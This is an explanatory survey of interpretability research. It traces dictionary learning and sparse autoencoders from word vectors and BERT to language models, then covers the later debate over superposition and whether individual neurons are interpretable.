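The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and the weighted sum of directions that replaces it. The second is a penalty equal to λ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. In the example, both descriptions of (1, 0) have no error, but the penalty is λ for d₁ alone and 4λ for 2d₁ + d₂ + d₃. Some versions instead limit how many coefficients can be nonzero. The method also has to limit the length of the directions. Otherwise, halving every coefficient and doubling the length of every direction would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

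Dictionary learning is the general name for methods of this kind. A dictionary with more directions than the layer has units is "overcomplete".

### Dictionaries for word vectors

A word vector is a list of numbers, often 300, that a program learns for each word from the words that occur near it. Tomas Mikolov and colleagues showed that taking the vector for "king", subtracting the vector for "man" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". This suggests that some properties of words correspond to directions. A reader usually can't interpret the individual numbers.

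Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, applied sparse coding to four sets of existing word vectors. For two of the sets, they turned 300 numbers per word into 3,000, more than 90% of them zero. To test whether people could make sense of the new dimensions, they showed judges four words that scored high on one dimension and an intruder that scored low, and asked them to find the intruder. In "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity", the intruder is "identity". Judges were right 57% of the time with the original vectors and 71% with the sparse ones, compared with 20% for guessing. The sparse vectors also raised scores by an average of 4.2 points on tasks such as classifying news and film reviews. However, the judges saw only the 25 dimensions with the highest variance from each set, and a typical dimension may be harder to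 interpret.

Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, studied what happens to a word with several senses. Suppose that a share α of the uses of "tie" refer to the garment and the rest to a drawn match. They predicted that

v(tie) ≈ α v(garment sense) + (1 − α) v(match sense),

where the vectors on the right are the ones the two senses would get if someone had labelled every use and the program had treated them as different words.

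Their argument starts from a simplified model of text in which the topic changes slowly, and words are more likely to appear if their vectors point in a direction associated with the current topic. In this model, one can get a word's vector by averaging the vectors of the words around it and applying a linear transformation that is the same for all words. If a share α of the words around "tie" comes from passages about clothes and the rest from passages about sport, the average is a mix of the two contexts in those proportions. Because the transformation is linear, the vector for "tie" is a mix of its clothes and sport senses in the same proportions.

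To test the prediction, Arora and colleagues created words with two known senses by picking random pairs of words and replacing both words in each pair with a single new word throughout Wikipedia. They then trained vectors for the new words and compared them with the predicted sums using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and unrelated vectors of this length score close to 0. With 1,000 pairs, the average similarity was 0.91 for GloVe, a widely used type of word vector. With 30,000 pairs, which replaced about 90% of the vocabulary, it was still 0.77.

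"Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy" also applied sparse coding to the vectors of real words, building each from at most five of about 2,000 directions. The five directions for "tie" related to clothing, league seasons, level scores, electrical wiring and opera singers. The opera direction is a mistake, and the paper notes that the method often gets the last direction or two wrong. Repeating the process from different random starting points produced mostly the same directions. In another test, a program used the dictionary to pick out a word's true senses from 20 candidates. When it chose four, 65% of its choices were correct and it found 75% of the true senses, about as good as graduate students who were not native English speakers.

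Arora and colleagues described a word's senses as lying in "linear superposition" within its vector, so the term "superposition" was already in use before later work. Their word vectors stay the same wherever the word appears, so the vector for "tie" includes the garment sense even in a football report. In contrast, a language model's layer has a new activation at every word, so its active features can describe that particular use.

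Sparse coding has to solve an optimisation problem for each new activation. Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017), in *SPINE*, trained a small network to do the job in one step:

z = f(x Wₑ + bₑ), x̂ = z Wₒ + bₒ.

The first formula, the encoder, turns a word vector x into a longer list of coefficients z. The second, the decoder, adds up directions weighted by those coefficients to produce x̂, a reconstruction of x. A network trained to reproduce its input is an autoencoder, and this one is a sparse autoencoder because training pushes most of z to zero. Here f is a ReLU capped at 1. The training loss penalises dimensions whose average activation is too high and values that are close to neither 0 nor 1, rather than the total size of the coefficients.

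Subramanian and colleagues expanded each word vector from 300 numbers to 1,000 and gave crowd workers an intruder test on 300 randomly chosen dimensions. For GloVe vectors, the workers found the intruder 23% of the time with the original numbers, 28% with Faruqui's method and 68% with SPINE. For word2vec vectors, they found it 26%, 42% and 75% of the time. Faruqui's method scored below its earlier 71%, probably in part because this test used random dimensions instead of high-variance ones. Dictionaries with 2,000 or more dimensions were even easier to interpret, but their vectors did much worse on practical tasks.

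### A dictionary for BERT

Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, applied dictionary learning to a transformer instead of word vectors. Olshausen was a co-author, which links the paper directly to the earlier research. They fitted a single dictionary to activations from all 12 layers of BERT, with the same two-part objective and a rule that coefficients can't be negative.

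One direction responded to "left" as a verb. At the input it did not distinguish "he left the country" from "his left hand", but by the fourth layer it separated them almost completely. A classifier that used only this direction's coefficient scored 96.5 on a combined measure of precision and recall, against 96.3 for a version of BERT trained to label parts of speech. This is a strong result for one number, although it concerns a single word and a direction chosen as a good example.

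Other directions responded to patterns that few people would have thought to look for. One responded to measurements with a conversion in brackets, such as "56 to 64 inches (140 to 160 cm)". None of its top 200 examples in the fourth or sixth layer fitted this pattern, but 95.5% did in the tenth. Yun and colleagues saw the ability to find such patterns as their method's main advantage over probes, which can only check for structure that a researcher already suspects.

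Yun and colleagues also edited sentences to see how a direction's coefficient changed. One direction responded to runs of adjectives, with a coefficient of 9.5 on a line about "exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun" songs. Replacing these with other positive adjectives gave 9.2, replacing them with negative ones gave 8.2, and an unrelated sentence gave 0. These edits show what activates the direction, but they don't show that BERT uses it, because Yun and colleagues never changed the activation to see whether the output changed.

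### When superposition occurs

None of this explained when or why a network would store more features than it has units. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues studied this in networks small enough to understand completely. They invented the data, so they knew the true features. One network had to pass five features through two dimensions and recover them with a ReLU. They made some features more important than others and varied how often the features were absent.

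When features were usually present, the network used its two dimensions to store the two most important features and dropped the other three. When features were absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. An active feature then produces a value of −1 for its opposite, which the ReLU sets to zero. When features were absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five in a pentagon. Neighbours in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so an active feature produces a value of about 0.31 for each of them, and a ReLU alone doesn't remove a positive number. The network therefore stored more features, but with some error. The change between arrangements was abrupt, and Elhage and colleagues compared it to a phase change in physics.

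A layer with n units has at most n directions that are exactly perpendicular to each other, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. A large layer can therefore represent many more features than it has units, with little interference between any two. Elhage and colleagues also showed that a network can compute with features in superposition. Their example network computes the absolute value function, as the two-pixel network does, but it computes many copies at once with too few units to give each copy its own.

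*Toy Models of Superposition* acknowledges that superposition "isn't a novel idea" and connects it with distributed representations and with compressed sensing, which recovers sparse signals from few measurements. Elhage and colleagues knew of no earlier clear demonstration of it in a neural network. Arora's experiment with made-up words came close, because the words' true components were known, but it tested whether the vectors of two senses add together, not whether training packs in more features than there are dimensions. The paper extended the earlier work with a theory of when this packing happens, though how far the theory applies outside small artificial networks was, in the paper's words, "very unclear".

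Other researchers have since used the toy model to study larger questions. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) trained versions with 1,000 features, some much more common than others. The networks represented the common features better. Most features had directions with a length close to 1 or 0, meaning the networks either kept or dropped them. Changing the weight decay, a training setting that usually discourages large weights, changed how much superposition occurred.

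Superposition can produce polysemantic units, but they can also arise without it. Bricken and colleagues tried to prevent superposition by training networks with very few active units, and the remaining units still had several meanings. They illustrate the reason with a single on-off unit and four equally common situations, A to D, each followed by a different word. Language models learn by minimising their average surprise at the next word. If the unit turns on only for A, the network predicts A's word with certainty and has to guess among three words the rest of the time, for an average surprise of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the unit turns on for both A and B, the network always has to guess between two words, for an average of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The unit with two meanings gives the lower average surprise, even though no features overlap. A unit with several meanings is therefore not sufficient evidence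 of superposition. By 2026, some researchers had come to think the field had misdiagnosed superposition.

### Sparse autoencoders for language models

Bricken and colleagues took a transformer with a single layer of 512 ordinary units and tried to split its activations into features. Their encoder and reconstruction were

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)ᵢ, x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ,

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and W, b and c are numbers learned in training. The quantity to minimise was the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the fᵢ. Apart from the biases b and c, and the encoder that computes the coefficients, this is the objective that Faruqui and colleagues had used. Bricken and colleagues called the task "mathematically identical to the classic problem of dictionary learning" and cited all four of the earlier projects on word vectors and BERT.

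SPINE already had a trained encoder, and *Position* (2025) traces sparse autoencoders with this kind of penalty to work on images by Coates and Ng in 2011. The standard formulas in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) are nearly the same as SPINE's. Bricken and colleagues chose an encoder over the classical algorithms partly for its speed on large datasets, but also for a new reason. A powerful search algorithm might recover features that the network itself cannot access. An encoder made of one matrix and a ReLU is about as powerful as the network's own layers, so the features it finds should be accessible to the network too.

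| Work | Activations | How it finds the coefficients | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faruqui and colleagues | Word vectors | Optimisation with a penalty on size | Intruder test, language tasks |
| Arora and colleagues | Word vectors | Search with at most five per word | Made-up words, choosing true senses |
| Subramanian and colleagues | Word vectors | Trained encoder | Intruder test, language tasks |
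| Yun and colleagues | All layers of BERT | Optimisation with a penalty on size | Labelled uses of "left", edited sentences |
| Bricken and colleagues | Hidden units of a one-layer transformer | Trained encoder | Blind scoring, ablation, setting features by hand |

Bricken and colleagues worked at a much larger scale than SPINE. SPINE's autoencoder learned from 15,000 words, while Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activations and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions. They studied one with 4,096 directions in most detail.

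The other difference was that they intervened on the network. Removing a feature that responded to Arabic script made the network worse at predicting Arabic text, and fixing features at high values made it generate text that matched the features' descriptions. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the places where the Arabic feature was active, and 98% of those where its activation was above 5. The unit that most resembled this feature responded to a mixture of languages other than English, so someone studying units one at a time would have missed the feature. Radford and colleagues had already generated text with their sentiment unit fixed in 2017, but here the method worked on directions that no single unit represented.

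To find out whether such features were typical, one member of the team scored features and units without knowing which was which. The samples came from the whole range of activations, not just the top examples. The median unit scored 0, meaning the scorer could not suggest what it represented. The median feature scored 12, on a scale where the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. A language model given a written description of a feature could tell which words the feature made more likely 74% of the time, compared with 58% for units and 50% for guessing.

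*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), by Cunningham and colleagues, reported similar results, and its features did better on automated descriptions than those from comparable methods. According to Bricken and colleagues, that project examined a six-layer model and built on earlier reports by Lee Sharkey and others, who had already tried a sparse autoencoder on a one-layer transformer. Bricken's group was exploring dictionary learning in parallel, as one of several approaches.

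### Controls, baselines and missing features

A sparse dictionary might reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the network learned. Even an untrained network gives different activations for different words, so sparse coding could find a direction for the word "file" in it. Bricken and colleagues tested this by shuffling the entries of each weight matrix in their network and training a new autoencoder on the shuffled network's activations. Many of the resulting features responded to a single word or symbol, including "file". Most of the others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of contexts such as computer code, and the team could not interpret them.

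That comparison supports their claim that training adds structure, but they made it by inspection rather than with the blind scoring they had used for the trained network. It also exposes a weakness in automated scores. The description "responds to the word 'file'" is accurate and would score highly, even though the feature came from a network with scrambled weights. Evidence from interventions is stronger because the autoencoder was not trained on how the activations affected the network's output. If a feature for Arabic script also makes Arabic words more likely, that connection must come from the network.

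Language researchers had already learned to check their results against random controls. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that badly designed probes sometimes seemed to extract more information from random word vectors than from trained ones. They argue that many of the objections to probes also apply to sparse autoencoders, including the objection that only interventions can show that a network uses what the method finds.

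The choice of baseline also matters. Individual units were a weak baseline in Bricken's network because most of them made no sense to the scorer. For a property that researchers can already name and label, the natural baseline is a probe trained on those labels. Yun and colleagues made such a comparison for the verb "left", but Bricken's main comparisons were with units.

*Position* recommends sparse autoencoders for discovering unknowns, much as Yun and colleagues had recommended dictionaries four years earlier. For Bricken's network, for example, the smallest dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, while the dictionary with 4,096 directions had three. One responded mostly to letters and another mostly to digits. Nobody could explain the third at first, but it turned out to respond to base64 strings that encode ordinary text, a category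 that a researcher would have been unlikely to build a probe for.

The same example shows that the number of features found depends on the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting and conjecture that a small dictionary summarises groups of similar features that a larger one separates. If so, counting the directions in a dictionary doesn't give the number of features in the network. Some features may not be single directions at all. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah considers whether a network might represent the days of the week along a continuous curve, with midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday.

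Dictionaries also leave part of the network's behaviour unexplained. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with reconstructions from 4,096 directions, the network kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer provides, and with 131,072 directions it kept 94.5%. They warned that the remainder probably depends on many rare features that each add little.

Olah later made a similar point about a much larger model. Anthropic had trained a sparse autoencoder with 13 million features on a version of Claude, and these included features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods. But Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections there, and each neighbourhood has at least a hundred of these. Olah estimated that the model had at least a hundred times more features than the dictionary, and suggested that the rarest might be impossible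 to extract unless dictionary learning became far more efficient.

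## Whether single units are the right thing to study

A sparse dictionary requires training a second network and leaves part of the first one's behaviour unexplained, so it is worth using only if the first network's own units are the wrong thing to study. Researchers have been testing whether single units are the right thing to study since 2013. By 2023 much of the circuits programme had decided they were not, but in 2026 several groups, including one with a co-author of "Zoom In", argued that the field had given up on units too early.

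### Random directions

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) is famous for showing that a change too small to notice can make a network misclassify a picture. It also reported a finding about what single units mean.

A unit's top pictures are the ones that activate it most. Szegedy and colleagues compared these with the top pictures for random directions, which are the pictures that maximise a randomly weighted sum of all the activations in a layer. In a network for handwritten digits, one unit's top pictures shared a round stroke at the bottom, and one random direction's top pictures shared a loop at the lower left. In AlexNet, the top photographs looked about as coherent for random directions as for units. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that "the natural basis" (the individual units) "is not better than a random basis" for inspecting a layer.

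The evidence for this is rows of pictures that a reader judges by eye, with no score and no count of how often each kind of direction looked meaningful. The inputs that activate a direction most strongly may resemble each other whatever the direction, as Bolukbasi's group later suspected in BERT. So the result may reflect the method of looking at top pictures more than it reflects the units.

In Network Dissection's later rotation test on AlexNet, individual units were more interpretable than random directions. *Feature Visualization* (2017), by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, reported something between this result and the earlier one. In their experience, random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than units did.

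### Switching units off

A unit can respond to something recognisable and still make no difference to the output. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this by ablation, which means switching a unit off and measuring the damage. For each unit they first calculated a class selectivity,

s = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

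where μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that excites it most and μ_rest is its average on all the other classes. A unit that averages 6 on aeroplanes and 2 on everything else has a selectivity of 4/8 = 0.5. A unit that responds only to aeroplanes scores 1, and one that responds equally to every class scores 0.

They then fixed each unit's output at zero and recorded how much worse the network did on test pictures. If the network depends most on selective units, removing them should do the most damage. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to do less damage than removing the others. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed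 no relationship. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, removing selective units also did no more damage than removing others.

Morcos and colleagues also found that networks that did better on new pictures seemed to depend less on any one unit. When they shuffled some of the training labels, so that a network had to memorise them, its accuracy fell faster as they removed more units. Among 200 networks trained on the same pictures with unshuffled labels, the five that did best on new pictures also withstood the removal of units better than the five that did worst. They suggested that highly selective units might even be harmful, and that methods such as activation maximisation might be misleading.

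They also pointed out that they had measured selectivity for classes, not for features, a limit that later summaries tend to omit. A curve detector responds to curves in pictures of cars, dogs and teapots, so its class selectivity could be close to 0, yet curve detectors were the circuits programme's best example of an understandable unit.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, answered within a few months. They repeated the ablations on AlexNet and a newer network, ResNet18, but measured accuracy for each class as well as the average. Removing a unit that responded to beds from a scene-trained AlexNet lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. With 365 scene classes, a 23-point loss on one lowers the average by only 0.06 points. Removing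 a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points.

For more than half the units in that layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Picking the worst-hit of 365 classes exaggerates the damage, since in some classes a few more pictures will be misclassified by chance. Zhou and colleagues controlled for this by rotating the layer at random, removing one of the rotated directions, and rotating back. The same exaggeration applies to random directions, yet the damage from removing units was more concentrated in particular classes. Removing a unit lowered overall accuracy only slightly more than removing a random direction.

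Removing more selective units lowered average accuracy less, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but lowered accuracy on the worst-hit class more. Zhou and colleagues also used a unit's class selectivity to predict which of the 365 classes its removal would hurt most, and were right 38% of the time on networks they had not used to fit the predictor. Removing the five most important units for a class lowered accuracy on that class by 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units made almost no difference.

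The 2018 results are compatible because a unit can be unimportant to a network's average score but very important to its ability to recognise bedrooms. The second fact matters for explaining how the network recognises them.

How much a network relies on single units also depends on how it is trained. Zhou and colleagues retrained AlexNet with dropout in the layer they were studying. Dropout switches off random units during training. Removing any one unit from the retrained network did less damage, and Network Dissection could label fewer of its units, though overall accuracy was only two points lower. Networks trained on the same task can therefore differ in how easy their units are to label.

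### Training selectivity up or down

Redundancy also weakens the evidence from ablation on both sides. If a network has two copies of a bed detector, removing either copy may do little damage, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that detecting beds is unimportant. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, blamed such redundancy for some of the conflicting results in the literature. In one of their examples, Donnelly and Roegiest found that removing Radford's sentiment unit had ambiguous effects, although setting the same unit by hand reliably changes what the network writes.

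Ablation also can't show whether a network had to learn selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed the training. They minimised

classification loss − α × average selectivity,

with the average taken over the units in each layer and then over the layers. A negative α makes training push selectivity down, and a positive α makes training push it up.

For ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, setting α to −1 reduced average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Accuracy was no worse than normal even when selectivity fell to 0.12. On CIFAR-10, another network lost only about two percentage points of accuracy when selectivity fell to a twentieth of its usual level. Increasing selectivity reduced accuracy even at the smallest setting tested, and at the largest, accuracy on Tiny ImageNet dropped to about 25%.

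Training could have satisfied the penalty by rotating the layer, which would keep the selectivity but spread it across units. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the weighted combination of units with the highest class selectivity they could find. That maximum also fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. So training had removed much of the selectivity, not only spread it across units.

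This is a strong result about what a network needs, but a weaker guide to which units to study, because most networks are trained without the penalty and do learn selective units. A network can rely on those units even if it could have managed without them. Later in 2020, the same two researchers made a broader case in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, suggesting that class selectivity in single neurons "may be a red herring". *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that class selectivity matters during the first passes through the training data, so it may be a useful stage in learning even if the finished network could do without it.

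Random directions are also a weak baseline for units, which can be better than random directions but worse than well-chosen ones. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared AlexNet's units with principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. By its measures, the components captured more of what the network does, and people found them easier to interpret.

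### Two examples that changed the programme

Cammarata says the field moved from studying single units to studying learned dictionaries because networks looked tangled, an impression that came in large part from a few examples in InceptionV1.

AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons?* describes the best-known polysemantic unit, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. According to the article, researchers who generated many different pictures that strongly activate such a unit found only cats and cars. If the unit were responding to some overlooked feature that cats and cars share, such as sleekness, other sleek things like snakes and ferrets should activate it too.

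The other example is a circuit that Olah and Cammarata found in 2019. One unit in InceptionV1 detected cars, and it had strong connections to units in the next layer that seemed to be dog detectors. Olah and colleagues took this to mean that the network was storing its car feature across the dog units. Cars and dogs seldom need detecting in the same place, so a later layer could distinguish them by which units were active together. This is the same idea as three features sharing two units, and it suggested a deeper problem than units being hard to name. If a network could have stored its car feature equally well across the dog, bird or boat units, researchers would learn very little about how it organises information from what a single unit detects, and they would have to separate the features before studying anything else.

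Results from language models seemed to confirm this. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* reports that when Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 describe GPT-2's units, the descriptions accounted for more than half the variation in activation for only 5,203 of 307,000 units. The post also lists three ways units can respond to unrelated things without superposition. In one, features have perpendicular directions that don't line up with units, so a rotation would be enough to separate them, without a dictionary larger than the layer.

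### The return to neurons

In a transformer, each unit in a layer of ordinary units calculates an activation. A matrix multiplies the layer's list of activations, and the model adds the result to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers read. Anyone comparing "neurons" with dictionary features has to decide whether to use the values from before or after that multiplication.

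*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Aryaman Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier comparisons used the numbers after the multiplication. (This is not the Arora of the word-sense experiments.) Most people use "units" to mean the numbers before the multiplication. Using the later numbers puts neurons at a disadvantage, because no function such as ReLU acts on each of them separately. The same is true of BERT's final output.

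Their main test used Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, and short phrases such as "The parents", after which the model should prefer "are" to "is". They scored every unit's contribution to that preference, kept the highest-scoring ones, and fixed all the others at their average activation. The measure of success, called faithfulness, is

(m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none),

where m is the strength of the preference for the correct verb with only the chosen units working, with none working, or with the full model. Suppose the preference is 4 in the full model, 0 with nothing working and 3.8 with the chosen units. The faithfulness is then 0.95. They also checked the reverse, that the model loses the preference when it keeps everything except the chosen units.

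Studying units instead of outputs made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Sparse autoencoder features still did slightly better until Arora and colleagues changed how they scored contributions. With the new method, about 200 units were enough for nearly perfect results on both checks. In a second task, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. Arora and colleagues found small groups of units for the intermediate step from city to state, and could change the model's answer by adjusting those units.

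This weakens a practical reason for using dictionaries, at least on these tasks. However, the grammar test has only four sentence templates, and a small circuit is not necessarily readable, since two hundred units could control a verb even if each of them also did several other things elsewhere.

In October 2026 Cammarata went further and argued that both of the classic examples had been misread. The interpretation of the car-to-dog circuit depended on some later unit recovering the car from the combination of dog units. Cammarata reports that no unit does this, and sees the connections as ordinary generalisation. It was also the only such circuit that "Zoom In" showed and the only one Cammarata ever saw. This is a serious problem for an example that so much later work relied on, although the toy models and the dictionary results don't depend on it.

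The cat-and-car unit is harder to dismiss, since nobody disputes that it responds to both. Cammarata argues that InceptionV1 was a poor example. Almost none of the units in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, with architectural improvements developed since to help deep layers learn, and judged 99–100% of the last-layer units easily interpretable. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. The smaller ones had coarser units, such as one car unit for many kinds of car, whereas superposition predicts units that combine unrelated things.

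If other people's judgements agree, this shows that vision networks don't have to contain crowded, confusing units, but it doesn't by itself show that units are better than other directions. Given Szegedy's random rows, we would also want to know what share of random directions in the same retrained layer look easy to interpret.

Cammarata's estimates for language models come from what the essay calls preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. Units in recent models can output both positive and negative numbers, so Cammarata counts each sign of a unit's activation separately and calls it a pole. About 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood.

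In this account, much of the apparent muddle in what units respond to comes from how they develop during training. One unit first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished unit might think it responded to unrelated things. Cammarata credits the idea to "a forgotten subsection" of the 2021 paper on multimodal neurons, which Cammarata co-wrote, so researchers had overlooked their own earlier finding.

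Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, followed in November with measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, the units in many layers are divided into groups called experts, and a component called a router chooses a few experts for each token (a word or part of a word). At each step, the team switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts. The model's loss, a measure of its average error in predicting the next token, rose by 2.9%.

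They traced which earlier components drive each unit and which later ones use it, then grouped the unit's activations into "modes" by the role they play. They found that most units had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect, but acknowledge that some units are genuinely polysemantic. AI agents wrote a description of each unit, and another model used it to imitate the unit word by word. Feeding in the imitation repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the unit. This test is more demanding than distinguishing a unit's passages from random text, because the description has to stand in for the unit while the model is running.

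Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, argue that earlier researchers studied what makes a unit fire when they should have studied what it outputs. A unit can fire on very different inputs, but each time it adds a multiple of the same fixed vector to the residual stream. They give the example of a unit in Llama 3.1 8B that contributes "John" both when the model is dealing with John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is dealing with the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the unit seems to respond to unrelated things, and an automated description of when it fires doesn't mention John, but its output has a single function.

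In the sampled cases, a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A unit's contribution also kept roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. Facts were more spread out, so making the model get one wrong usually required changing many units, but those units mostly represented concepts related to the fact.

*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) had already classified units by how their input and output weights relate, because other researchers were using only the contexts that activate a unit or only its output weights. Shone and Dunlap added a large set of interventions and, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, some practical tests. Units they had selected by reading them detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers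 trained on labelled examples. Units selected this way also steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

### Larger models, thresholds and test data

The most detailed challenge so far came on 28 November, in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026). inneratom-ai noted that Goodfire, the company where Cammarata and Tigges work, had taken its sparsity figures from a single model, and made the same kind of measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The post reports how many units each model has to keep per token if loss is allowed to rise by the same 2.9%.

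As models in Google's Gemma 3 family grow, the share of units they need falls from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of units grows 36-fold, so the number needed per token rises from about 14,000 to 286,000. This number also rises with size in the other three families of ordinary (dense) models: sixfold in Qwen3, 2.3-fold in OLMo and 1.4-fold in Granite, though these families cover narrower size ranges.

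Larger models concentrate their work in a smaller share of their units, but a person or an AI agent would have to read more to account for one prediction. We can't tell from either trend whether the active units are understandable. The post's title claims more than these trends support, and inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test Cammarata's 90% figure.

The choice of model also matters. Goodfire's 92.2% figure excludes a shared expert that is active for every token. When inneratom-ai included that expert's units, the same procedure kept about 18% of active units instead of 7.8%, or 12% if all the units were ranked together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the units' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sends similar tokens to each expert. Sorting those tokens with a standard clustering method made the units look almost as selective. inneratom-ai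 had not run that check on Goodfire's model, where the router depends much less on what the token is.

Herbst, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, had already found that units in the experts of mixture-of-experts models are consistently less polysemantic than units in dense models, and that the gap widens as the router uses a smaller share of the experts. But Cammarata found the two kinds of model roughly similar. Qwen3-32B is a dense model. Different definitions of "polysemantic" may explain the disagreement, but these results are a good reason not to treat a mixture-of-experts model as typical.

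Cammarata says the 90% figure also depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on how closely related two jobs must be to count as one. A unit for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. One rater might treat those responses as part of the same job, and another might call them a second job. Counting only strong activations, Cammarata estimates from small samples that the share of units that aren't arbitrary mixtures is closer to 97%. Ignoring weak activations is easier to defend now that Tigges and colleagues have shown how little the model's average loss depends on them.

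However, an average can hide large changes on specific tasks. Removing the bed unit also barely changed AlexNet's overall accuracy. A 2.9% rise in loss could be spread thinly over all text or concentrated in a few abilities, and only results broken down by task can show which.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a similar worry about the text itself. People want interpretability partly to anticipate behaviour that nobody has seen yet, so descriptions that work on familiar documents may fail where they are most needed. The post proposes trying random sequences whose pattern the model has to work out on the spot, nonsense, system prompts, and prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. BERT's neuron 221, whose apparent meaning changed with the dataset, suggests that this is more than a theoretical concern.

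inneratom-ai credits researchers at Transluce, where Arora and Wu work, with showing in November 2025 that circuits of neurons can be both small and faithful. Tigges and colleagues cite that work and describe their own as building on a growing literature. Others also made the general claim that neurons had been underrated, and Tigges and colleagues mostly add the descriptions and the analysis of roles.

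### Whether the old and new tests disagree

| Study | Networks | What it measured | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szegedy and colleagues | Digit network, AlexNet | Whether top pictures look alike | Random directions, by eye |
| Bau and colleagues | AlexNet | Overlap with labelled concepts | Random rotations |
| Morcos and colleagues | Three image networks | Average damage from ablation | Less selective units |
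| Zhou and colleagues | AlexNet, ResNet18 | Damage to each class | Random rotation |
| Leavitt and Morcos | Three image networks | Accuracy after changing selectivity in training | Ordinary training |
| Arora and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Size of a faithful circuit | Layer outputs, autoencoder features |
| Cammarata | Retrained InceptionV1 | Share of legible units | Original InceptionV1 |
| Tigges and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Sparsity, roles, accuracy of descriptions | Random text; a set of random directions |
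| Shone and Dunlap | Language models including Llama 3.1 8B | What a unit adds to the stream | What makes it fire |

Most of these results are compatible. Leavitt and Morcos showed that image networks can be trained to work without class-selective units. The 2026 studies examine units in language models that were not trained that way, and those units mostly do something other than represent classes. A critic could accept every measurement in the later studies and still argue that a different training method would have produced an equally good model with uninterpretable units.

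Part of the confusion comes from the word "monosemantic". *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists five criteria that researchers use for it, including firing on a coherent set of inputs, having a short description and playing a single causal role. A unit can meet one and fail another. The "John" unit fails the input criterion but meets the causal one, judging by its contribution to the output. The cat-and-car unit clearly fails the input criterion, and it would meet the causal one only if later layers used it the same way for cats as for cars.

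Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests how both camps could be partly right. The residual stream carries information for many layers at once, so it needs to compress features far more than the units that write to it do. If superposition is common in the stream and rare among the units, it makes sense to study the stream with dictionaries and the computation through neurons. Linsefors presents this as a belief and gives reasons for it, including that superposition everywhere would create too much interference.

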